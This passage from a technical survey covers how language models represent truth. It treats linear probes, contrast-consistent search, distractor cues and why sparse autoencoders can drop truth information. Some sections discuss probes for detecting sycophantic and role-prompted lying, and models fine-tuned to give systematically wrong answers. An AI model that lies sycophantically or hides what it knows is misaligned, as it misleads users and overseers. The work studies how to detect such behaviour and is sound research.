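Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane is a stage in the model's processing and that early probes mostly capture sentence polarity. But a direction that detected only polarity (whether the statement contains "not") would give true and false affirmative statements the same score. The early probes seem instead to capture whether the city belongs with the country. The model may retrieve this association first and combine it with the "not" a few layers later, though the experiments don't test that directly.

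### Harder tasks and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to judge a statement, using nine tasks. The table shows the share of the variation in layer 25 activations that lay along each task's own truth direction. The last column gives the share along the most variable direction perpendicular to it.

| Task | Example | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
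|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Count over 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Count over 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. | 1.1% | 42.6% |
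| Two counts over 6 cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| One arithmetic step | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Two steps | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Three steps | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For counting over five cities, a probe trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.82, although its direction accounted for about 1% of the variance. A method that picks the direction with the most variance would almost certainly pick a different one on this task, but it would have a much better chance of finding truth on negated facts.

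The layer at which probes could read truth also varied by task. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from the early to middle layers, while arithmetic and real counting required later ones. Probes trained on easy tasks transferred poorly to hard ones. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, while one trained on the harder task scored 0.82. The score dropped as soon as the list had three cities. With two, the model can check that both are in the country, so it may not need to count.

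Transfer the other way could work well. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks of recalling city locations, which share almost no vocabulary with the arithmetic task. This is some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction, and it comes from the same model in which the simpler probes fail on the task of counting over five cities.

The poor results on hard tasks have at least two other possible explanations. Poulis and colleagues point out that the harder statements were also longer. They did not analyse the model's answers, so poor probe results could also mean that the model had not computed whether the statement was true.

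Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks, the truth directions found with the instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. Directions found under different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned with each other. With instructions, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on the recall tasks, where it had transferred only weakly without them. An unrelated sentence of the same length, "Green table running bright.", also shifted the direction, but less, and didn't improve transfer.

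*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that adding background text to statements generally moved true and false ones further apart in the model's activations. Context that contradicted the model's knowledge changed their geometry more than context that agreed with it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

All these experiments used factual or arithmetic statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work across all domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they compared five types of truth:

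- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as the transitivity of implication;
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

Ying and colleagues added two sets of lies. In the first, the model answered science questions and then received the same questions from a supposed expert who had already stated an answer. A reply counted as a sycophantic lie if the model changed its original answer to match the expert's. In the honest comparison cases, the expert agreed with the original answer. In the second set, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so they counted true ones as lies and called this expectation-inverted lying.

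Logistic regression separated the classes almost perfectly within every domain, with AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe.

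This supports the main argument of Ying and colleagues, that failed transfer doesn't prove there is no general direction. Training a probe on one domain doesn't favour the general direction if a narrower one works just as well there. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found something similar in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They trained on more than 40 datasets, and adding variety improved generalisation much more than adding examples.

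It is less clear what the joint probe detects. It has to rank true statements above false ones on the ordinary set and do the opposite on the expectation-inverted set, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone. A direction that reverses when the prompt calls for dishonesty could fit both sets of labels, much as t_P reverses with "not". Such a direction might track whether a statement is appropriate in context more closely than whether it is true.

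Because the labels in this set are inverted, a perfect detector of factual truth would score 0, and a perfect detector of compliance with the prompt would score 1. The probes scored 0.55, which is far from both.

The labels are less of a problem for sycophancy, because they record whether the model repeats its earlier answer. That is close to the fourth property in the opening section, outputting what it treats as true. The probes still failed when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every sycophantic answer was also wrong. The difficulty of the questions could partly explain this, given what Poulis and colleagues found about counting and arithmetic.

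Ying and colleagues partly attribute the lack of a single truth direction to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. With more strongly regularised probes, transfer from factual truth to sycophancy was 0.74 in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed reduced alignment only with this stronger regularisation.

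### Measuring whether two directions agree

Researchers often compare truth directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine can be misleading. Suppose activations have three entries but only the first varies in the test data. The directions (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.01, yet they rank the test statements in the same order.

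Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For two directions v and w it is

vᵀΣw / √((vᵀΣv)(wᵀΣw)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. This is simply the correlation between the two scores across the test statements. In the example it equals 1, because the entries in which v and w differ never vary.

Ying and colleagues tested how well the similarity between probes trained on two domains predicted transfer between those domains. With the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of their variation lay along fewer than 100 directions, so the ordinary cosine mostly compared weights that hardly affected the scores.

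*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) offers an explanation for the near-perfect linear relation between Mahalanobis similarity and AUROC. It assumes that the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves with the same standard deviation and centres s standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the other probe separates the classes well, the Mahalanobis similarity is about s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1, 2 and 3, the similarity is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, and the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, so the points lie close to a straight line. The relation weakens when the classes are unbalanced or when the reference direction is a difference of means.

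The high R² is less surprising than it looks, because a score that correlates strongly with a probe that already separates true from false statements will separate them too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the target domain, so it can explain transfer but can't predict it without labels from that domain.

A low ordinary cosine similarity between two truth directions is weak evidence that they differ in practice. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues found after adding instructions are therefore weak evidence too, although their transfer tests also showed sharp drops at some layers.

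### Removing and adding directions

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five probes, all at right angles to each other, were accurate across domains. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. After deleting these five directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on each domain alone. Most of these were still accurate on their own domain but performed at about chance on the others.

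Another experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. After one type of truth was erased, new probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but their transfer became uneven, succeeding on some domains and failing completely on others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information was in directions common to three to six domains, rather than in a single universal direction or in directions specific to one domain.

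The domain-specific directions are the least certain of these findings. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote most of the true and false statements, and any quirk in how it wrote one type of statement would show up as a direction that works only for that type. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that such quirks may exist.

Their steering experiment provides some evidence that the domain-specific directions do more than reflect wording. They added directions to a middle layer of an 8B Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, reducing those odds by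 about 7%.

These effects are small, and they were smallest where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. A random direction of the same length would be a useful baseline. The test also gave the specific directions an advantage, because many of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. So the result shows that a general direction can be good for detecting falsehoods but poor for steering factual answers, though it doesn't rule out that models use general truth directions.

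### Scoring a feature against the wrong direction

These results complicate comparisons between unsupervised features and a single truth direction. In the four-point example, a feature exactly aligned with t_P has a cosine of 0 with t_G. Its AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements, 0 on negated ones and 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two. A researcher who saw only the mixture would conclude that the feature is unrelated to truth.

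Adding a second feature that detects "not" doesn't help a linear classifier, because truth is the product of the two features and a weighted sum can't compute a product. The classifier needs either the general truth direction t_G or a feature specific to one polarity. An axis found without labels can have the same problem if it tracks polarity instead of truth.

The same thing can happen across domains. A probe trained on sycophantic lying was nearly perfect on its own data but scored only 0.60 on definitional statements. A sparse-autoencoder latent that tracked sycophancy equally well could score just as low on definitions. It would be a bad detector of factual truth, but the low score wouldn't be evidence that the autoencoder had lost the information about sycophancy.

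A fairer test reports AUROC separately for each polarity and domain, and treats values near 0 as a sign that the feature carries truth information with the sign reversed. It also compares the feature's scores with those of several labelled probes on the same statements. Splitting the results this way makes a weak feature easier to defend, because among thousands of latents some will separate true from false statements in a small subset by chance. To show that a latent tracks a narrower kind of truth, researchers therefore need to choose the subset in advance and test the latent on new statements from it.

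## Directions found from contrast pairs without truth labels

If someone answers a yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", exactly one of the two texts is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses this fact instead of labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it alongside a simpler method, which takes the direction in which the activations of the two texts differ most. Both methods find a direction that separates true texts from false ones when truth is the largest systematic difference left between the texts. When another difference is larger, they usually find a direction that reflects it instead, even though a probe trained on labels can still distinguish true texts from false ones using the same activations.

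### The steps of CCS

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the contrast pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS uses the activation at the last token of each text.

These activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one of them is true. The effect of the last word is much the same in every pair, so normalisation can remove it. The researcher averages all the "Yes" activations in the dataset and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" activations. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly depend on the individual question.

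A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of them is 0.

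| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both terms are needed because a probe can reduce the consistency loss to zero by outputting 0.5 for every text, or the confidence loss to zero by outputting 0 for every text. Together, the terms push the probe towards confident and opposite answers to the two texts in a pair.

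The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can therefore divide statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. This is the problem of choosing a sign from the opening section. Burns and colleagues describe a way to solve it without labels, using combined statements. If "cats are mammals" and "snow is black" fall into different groups, one of them is false, so "cats are mammals and snow is black" must be false too. The group containing the combined statement is then the false one. This only works if the probe also classifies combined statements correctly.

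Training starts from random weights and can produce different probes, so the method repeats it ten times and keeps the probe with the lowest loss.

### The direction of greatest difference

The simpler method needs no loss function. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. The top principal component of these differences is the direction v with the largest sum of squared scores, as in the ten-pair example in the opening section. The researcher then splits the questions into two groups by the sign of their scores.

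Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods tend to agree. Let X be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the "No" text. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY.

The first two parts are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last part adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So a direction along which pairs differ a lot also tends to have a low CCS loss.

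### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic and answering questions about a passage. The models, such as T5 and GPT-J, are small and old by current standards. The averages below cover five models and exclude a sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

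| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, with a cut-off that splits them evenly | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS attracted attention because it beat the model's own answers by 4 points without using labels or reading the output. However, it fell 12.5 points short of directions learned from labels. It also beat the top principal component by only 1.1 points, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency rule.

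Another experiment tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is unreliable. A prefix of absurdly wrong answers cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have represented the right answers internally while outputting wrong ones, but the prefix may also simply have disrupted its output, since a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect.

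Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often salient, meaning it accounts for much of the variation among pair differences. The methods depend on this.

### When something else varies more

Suppose each prompt quotes someone's opinion on the question, and the opinion is right half the time. Suppose also that the difference between the pair's activations has two perpendicular components. The first is +1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and −1 if "No" is. The second is +2 if "Yes" matches the quoted opinion and −2 if "No" does.

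| Correct answer | Quoted opinion | Difference | Score on (0, 1) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| No | No | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |

The variance is 1 along the truth direction (1, 0) and 4 along the opinion direction (0, 1), so the top principal component is (0, 1), which accounts for 80% of the total variance. This component predicts the quoted opinion perfectly but predicts the correct answer in only half the cases, which is no better than guessing.

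If the opinion entry is +0.5 or −0.5 instead, its variance falls to 0.25 and truth accounts for 80% of the total variance. The top component is then (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly.

With labels, the difference of means points along (1, 0) in both cases, because the pair differences average (1, 0) where "Yes" is correct and (−1, 0) where "No" is correct, regardless of the size of the opinion entry.

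The truth entry is the same in both versions, yet the gap between the methods falls from 50 percentage points to zero. A gap that large can therefore occur even when the activations represent truth perfectly clearly. In the first version, the second principal component is exactly the truth direction, so pairing and subtraction preserve the information. The method loses it only because it keeps just the top component, and someone would need labels or some other clue to know that the second is better.

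CCS behaves a little differently because training can enlarge its weights. Suppose each difference splits evenly between the two texts, so that opinion contributes +1 and −1 to their activations and truth contributes +0.5 and −0.5. With weights of length 1, the CCS loss in the first version is 0.07 along the opinion direction and 0.14 along the truth direction. With weights of length 10, both losses are below 0.0001. The loss therefore barely distinguishes the two properties once the weights are large, but training that starts from small weights will usually reach the more salient one first.

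### Any yes-no property can satisfy the loss

The example has only two candidate properties, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-no property of the questions is a candidate.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the loss gives

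consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. For instance, let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The probe correctly predicts "Yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and "No" for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" It also wrongly predicts "Yes" for "Are cats reptiles?", but its loss is still zero. For 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ ways to set h to 0 or 1, more than a million, and all have the same loss.

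They also prove a version of the result for probes that are not fully confident. For example, if a question has p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, replacing each probability by one minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.7. The answer flips from "Yes" to "No", but the consistency loss stays at 0.01. Flipping the answers to selected questions in this way can turn any probe into one that follows any chosen rule. The original confidence loss changes slightly, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. They therefore use, in this proof and in their experiments, a symmetrical version that treats both alike.

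The theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute a given rule from the activations, or that training would find it. The first gap matters little on training data, since a linear probe with enough weights can fit even random labels. The second matters more, because CCS often does find something close to truth, so some preference for truth must come from the activations, the prompts or the training procedure. The proof does rule out the argument that CCS finds truth because few other properties are consistent in this way.

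### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested which properties the methods find in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and one task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They compared CCS, the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters.

In the first experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the rest had "Shed". All three methods classified the reviews well on unmodified prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the modified ones. The principal component and k-means mostly divided the modified prompts by the added word. CCS's results varied with its random starting weights, and many runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

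A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion better than they predicted the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could simply be detecting whether the word at the end of the text matches the word in Alice's sentence, so this result doesn't show that the methods had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

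In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice, as an anti-capitalist, avoided the answer "company", and then asked about a new text without stating her opinion of it. For texts about companies, nearly half the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given, though they stayed accurate on other topics. The principal component and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text.

The effect varied with the model and task. When Chinchilla classified encyclopedia entries by topic, the top principal component still separated correct from incorrect choices well, and the Banana/Shed distinction lay along the second. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times before it distracted the model. The worked example predicts these results if the added cue is sometimes more salient than the answer and sometimes less.

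Logistic regression worked well throughout, but the reported accuracy is only for its own training data. Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word experiment on another model, Mistral-7B, and tested on new examples. Logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.53 for CCS and 0.51 for the top component. This is better evidence that the activations still contained the answer when the unsupervised methods missed it.

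### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues suggest that adding "Banana" to both texts in a pair matters because models also represent combinations of features, such as the answer "positive" together with "Banana". Subtraction should cancel "Banana" itself, which is in both texts, but not a combination found in only one of them.

Suppose that, because of such a combination, the "positive" and "negative" activations differ by 5 along some direction in Banana prompts but by only 1 in Shed prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 3, leaving +2 for Banana and −2 for Shed. The direction now separates Banana pairs from Shed pairs, even though the word is the same in both texts of each pair.

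To fix this, they normalise each group separately. They average the two activations of each pair and run a clustering algorithm on these averages. The algorithm should separate Banana prompts from Shed prompts but not separate pairs by the correct answer, because each average combines one true text and one false one. The method then subtracts 5 within the Banana cluster and 1 within the Shed cluster. This removes the distraction, so truth can become the top component.

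| Method (Mistral-7B) | Random words | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

Clustering recovers much of the lost accuracy without using labels, which supports the idea that distractions caused much of the gap. Some of the gap remains, and clustering hardly helps the top component in the case of Alice's opinion. The method also works only if the distraction forms visible clusters. Ten independent yes-no distractions would produce up to 1,024 groups, too many for a dataset of ordinary size.

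Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. They couldn't reproduce the distraction caused by the anti-capitalist Alice, since ordinary CCS stayed accurate on three smaller models. They think model size is the most likely reason, because a smaller model may not represent Alice's implied opinion clearly enough to distract a probe.

Clustering also made no difference to the effect of prompt wording. They asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included many common misconceptions, either plainly or after an instruction to take each claim literally and avoid popular myths. The top component's accuracy was 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with the instruction, with or without clustering. They attribute the improvement to the model simulating a more careful source, and note that clustering can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character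 it simulates. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the instruction reduced the gap between the two methods from 0.15 to 0.02. The instruction therefore seems to have made truth more salient without adding much information that a linear probe could use.

### Labels and no labels on the same pairs

Comparisons between supervised and unsupervised probes are often uneven because the probes read different activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds on the same contrast pairs. They fine-tuned 96 models, from eight base models and twelve tasks, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one addition task, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

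In the hardest test, probes were trained on easy questions in Alice's prompts and applied to hard questions in Bob's, where the model's output was often wrong. Each probe's AUROC was rescaled so that 0 matches a probe trained on Bob's answers and 1 matches a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. Averaged over tasks, these two reference probes have AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87.

Logistic regression on the contrast pairs scored 0.75 and the difference of means 0.72. CCS and the top component both scored 0.54, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. All four methods used the same pairs, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain the gap. Besides labels, the supervised probes had the advantage of separate weights for the two texts of a pair. The gap also varied by task. On film and product sentiment, where truth seems to be salient, CCS scored 0.93 and logistic regression 0.92. On judging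 whether one sentence implies another, CCS scored 0.35 and logistic regression 0.86.

An unsupervised method can train directly on questions nobody can label, which should be a clear advantage. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training on all the data, including hard questions and Bob's prompts. CCS's score fell from 0.54 to 0.15, and the top component's fell from 0.54 to 0.36. A likely reason is that the mixture adds another salient property, which is whether an answer is the one the character in the prompt would give. This property matches truth in Alice's prompts but often conflicts with it in Bob's.

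Varying the wording of the prompts had an even larger effect. These are the scores for Mistral-7B, again with training on Alice's easy questions:

| Method | One prompt format | Ten or more formats | Varied formats with a standard final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of means on pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
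| Top component | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

When the formats varied, the unsupervised methods recovered almost nothing, while logistic regression did only slightly worse. Once every prompt ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", the top component did about as well as logistic regression. The result comes from one base model, but it shows that the size of the gap between unsupervised methods and logistic regression may have little to do with whether the model represents truth.

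In later layers, supervised probes that worked well on Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's wrong output on Bob's, so they needed a more careful choice of layer. The one advantage of the unsupervised probes, CCS and the top component, was that they rarely did this and their accuracy on Alice's prompts was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's.

### Cues found in ordinary data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for distractions more likely to occur in practice than the word "Banana" at the end of an entry. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and included both methods that prompt the model and methods that train a probe.

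One set of tests used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The tests changed a randomly chosen solution from each pair by having a character agree with it, adding punctuation or changing its tense. Performance fell most with the most salient cue, a character's agreement, which tests for sycophancy.

Another dataset, LIAR, contains political claims with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. The prompt specified which of the two to judge. Most methods classified the claims by leaning in both cases, so they did well when asked for leaning and poorly when asked for correctness. Political leaning was a distraction already present in the claims, rather than one that had been inserted. On a set of online comments, toxicity had the same effect on judgements about other kinds of incivility.

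A supervised probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements was also unreliable on the new tasks, so labels from an easy task don't necessarily help on a different one. Those statements were a risky choice for training because their wording alone is enough to predict the labels.

Unbalanced training data also causes problems, partly because of normalisation. Suppose the truth entry of the pair difference is +1 or −1, and "No" is the correct answer for 99% of the examples, as it might be when most computer commands are harmless. The average is then −0.98, and subtracting it leaves −0.02 for almost every pair and +1.98 for the rest. The variance along the truth direction is 0.04, compared with 1 for balanced data, so even a weak distraction can have a larger variance. If "No" is always correct, normalisation removes truth from the training data completely. Canavan and colleagues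 tested both kinds of training set, as well as datasets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method was reliable on any of these problems. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

### Mixed facts and mixed polarity

The distraction can also come from truth itself, if true and false statements differ in several ways within one dataset. The opening section gave the AUROC of Vicidomini's label-free axis, the top component of pair differences, on common facts and on a mixed dataset. A third dataset, CounterFact, which contains many obscure facts, helps to separate two explanations for the larger gap on the mixture:

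| Dataset | Label-free axis | Labelled probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA together | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly, yet the gap on CounterFact is barely larger than on common facts. The gap more than triples when the material is mixed. Vicidomini concludes that variety matters more than missing knowledge, because the truth direction differs between kinds of fact. Testing TruthfulQA on its own would be a useful comparison, since the axis might do poorly on its questions about misconceptions even without mixing.

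Mixing affirmative and negated statements gives a clearer case, because the previous section's two directions predict the outcome. The difference between a true and a false statement is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative pairs and to t_G − t_P for negated ones. With equal numbers of each, the average squared score along a direction v is proportional to

(v · t_G)² + (v · t_P)².

If the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P are at right angles, the top component of the mixed pairs points along the longer one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of −0.415, and a negative cosine means that t_P is longer. The top component should therefore follow t_P, and Vicidomini found that it did, with a cosine of 0.959 to t_P and 0.157 to t_G.

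As the previous section showed, an axis along t_P has an accuracy of only about 0.5 on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements. A researcher could split the statements by whether they contain "not" and choose the axis's sign separately for each group. This would recover most of the lost accuracy without any truth labels.

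## How sparse autoencoders are trained and why truth can be left out

Unlike methods based on contrast pairs, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from activations on ordinary text, which isn't paired into true and false statements. The aim is a dictionary of latents that covers everything the model represents at one layer. An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still leave truth out, because truth is often a small part of an activation and training penalizes only the total reconstruction error.

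The dictionary has far more latents than an activation has entries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from the small model Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 entries. The dictionary is this large because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than an activation has entries by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time. An SAE is meant to separate the overlapping features by explaining each activation with only a few latents.

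### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of latent activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = f(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc reads one latent's value from the activation, much as a probe would, and each column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction. The two b's are fixed offsets, and f sets most latents to zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make

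‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

as small as possible on average, usually over hundreds of millions of tokens. The first part is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second part penalises codes with too many or too large active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The loss contains no true/false labels and no term for how the model uses the activation. It therefore weights a truth component of length 1 the same as any other component of length 1, even if the model's answer depends on the truth component.

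The main variants of SAE differ in f:

- **ReLU** replaces negative values with zero. The penalty S is the sum of the latent activations, known as an L1 penalty.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- **JumpReLU** leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The number of active latents can vary from token to token.

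BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations. After training, researchers convert the SAE to a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

### An activation that loses its truth component

Suppose the activation at the end of "The city of Paris is in France." is the sum of five components at right angles to each other. Four of them reflect topic and wording and have sizes 8, 6, 5 and 4. The fifth is truth, with size 1. The squared length of the activation is

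64 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 1 = 142.

Suppose also that the SAE has one latent for each component and that TopK keeps the four largest. These account for 141/142, or 99.3%, of the squared length. Keeping truth instead of the component of size 4 would reduce this to 126/142, or 88.7%. The SAE's code therefore gives the best reconstruction possible with four latents, but it contains no information about truth.

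Suppose a false statement has the same first four components but a truth component of −1. A direction learned from labels scores the true statement +1 and the false one −1, however large the other components are. But their reconstructions are identical, so no classifier can use the latents to tell them apart, no matter how many labels it has. The reconstruction error x − x̂ is +1 along the truth direction for the true statement, −1 for the false one, and zero in the other components, so a probe trained on the error would classify them perfectly.

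The other two variants also drop the truth component in this example. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 2 gives the same result as TopK. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, each latent's value z minimises (a − z)² + λz, where a is the size of its component. The solution is z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the penalty shrinks the other four components to 7, 5, 4 and 3 and reduces truth to 0.

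Which component TopK drops depends on their sizes. If truth had size 4.5, TopK would keep it and drop the component of size 4. Truth makes up 0.7% of the squared length in this example. Poulis and colleagues measured a similar share of variance for multi-step arithmetic, but 17% for simple facts about cities. Both measurements come from datasets containing only such statements, so truth's share of the variation in general text is presumably much smaller.

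Low variance is one of several possible reasons an SAE might miss truth. The experiments below used synthetic features or concepts other than truth, such as a word's first letter, so applying their results to truth is an inference.

### Massive activations and misleading scores

Researchers usually judge an SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstructions account for. A few entries in the activation vectors can dominate this score because they are very large at certain tokens. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract the model's attention largely regardless of their content.

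Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. SAEs rebuild this direction almost exactly, so if w is its share of the variance,

unexplained share of everything ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance (w). The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction.

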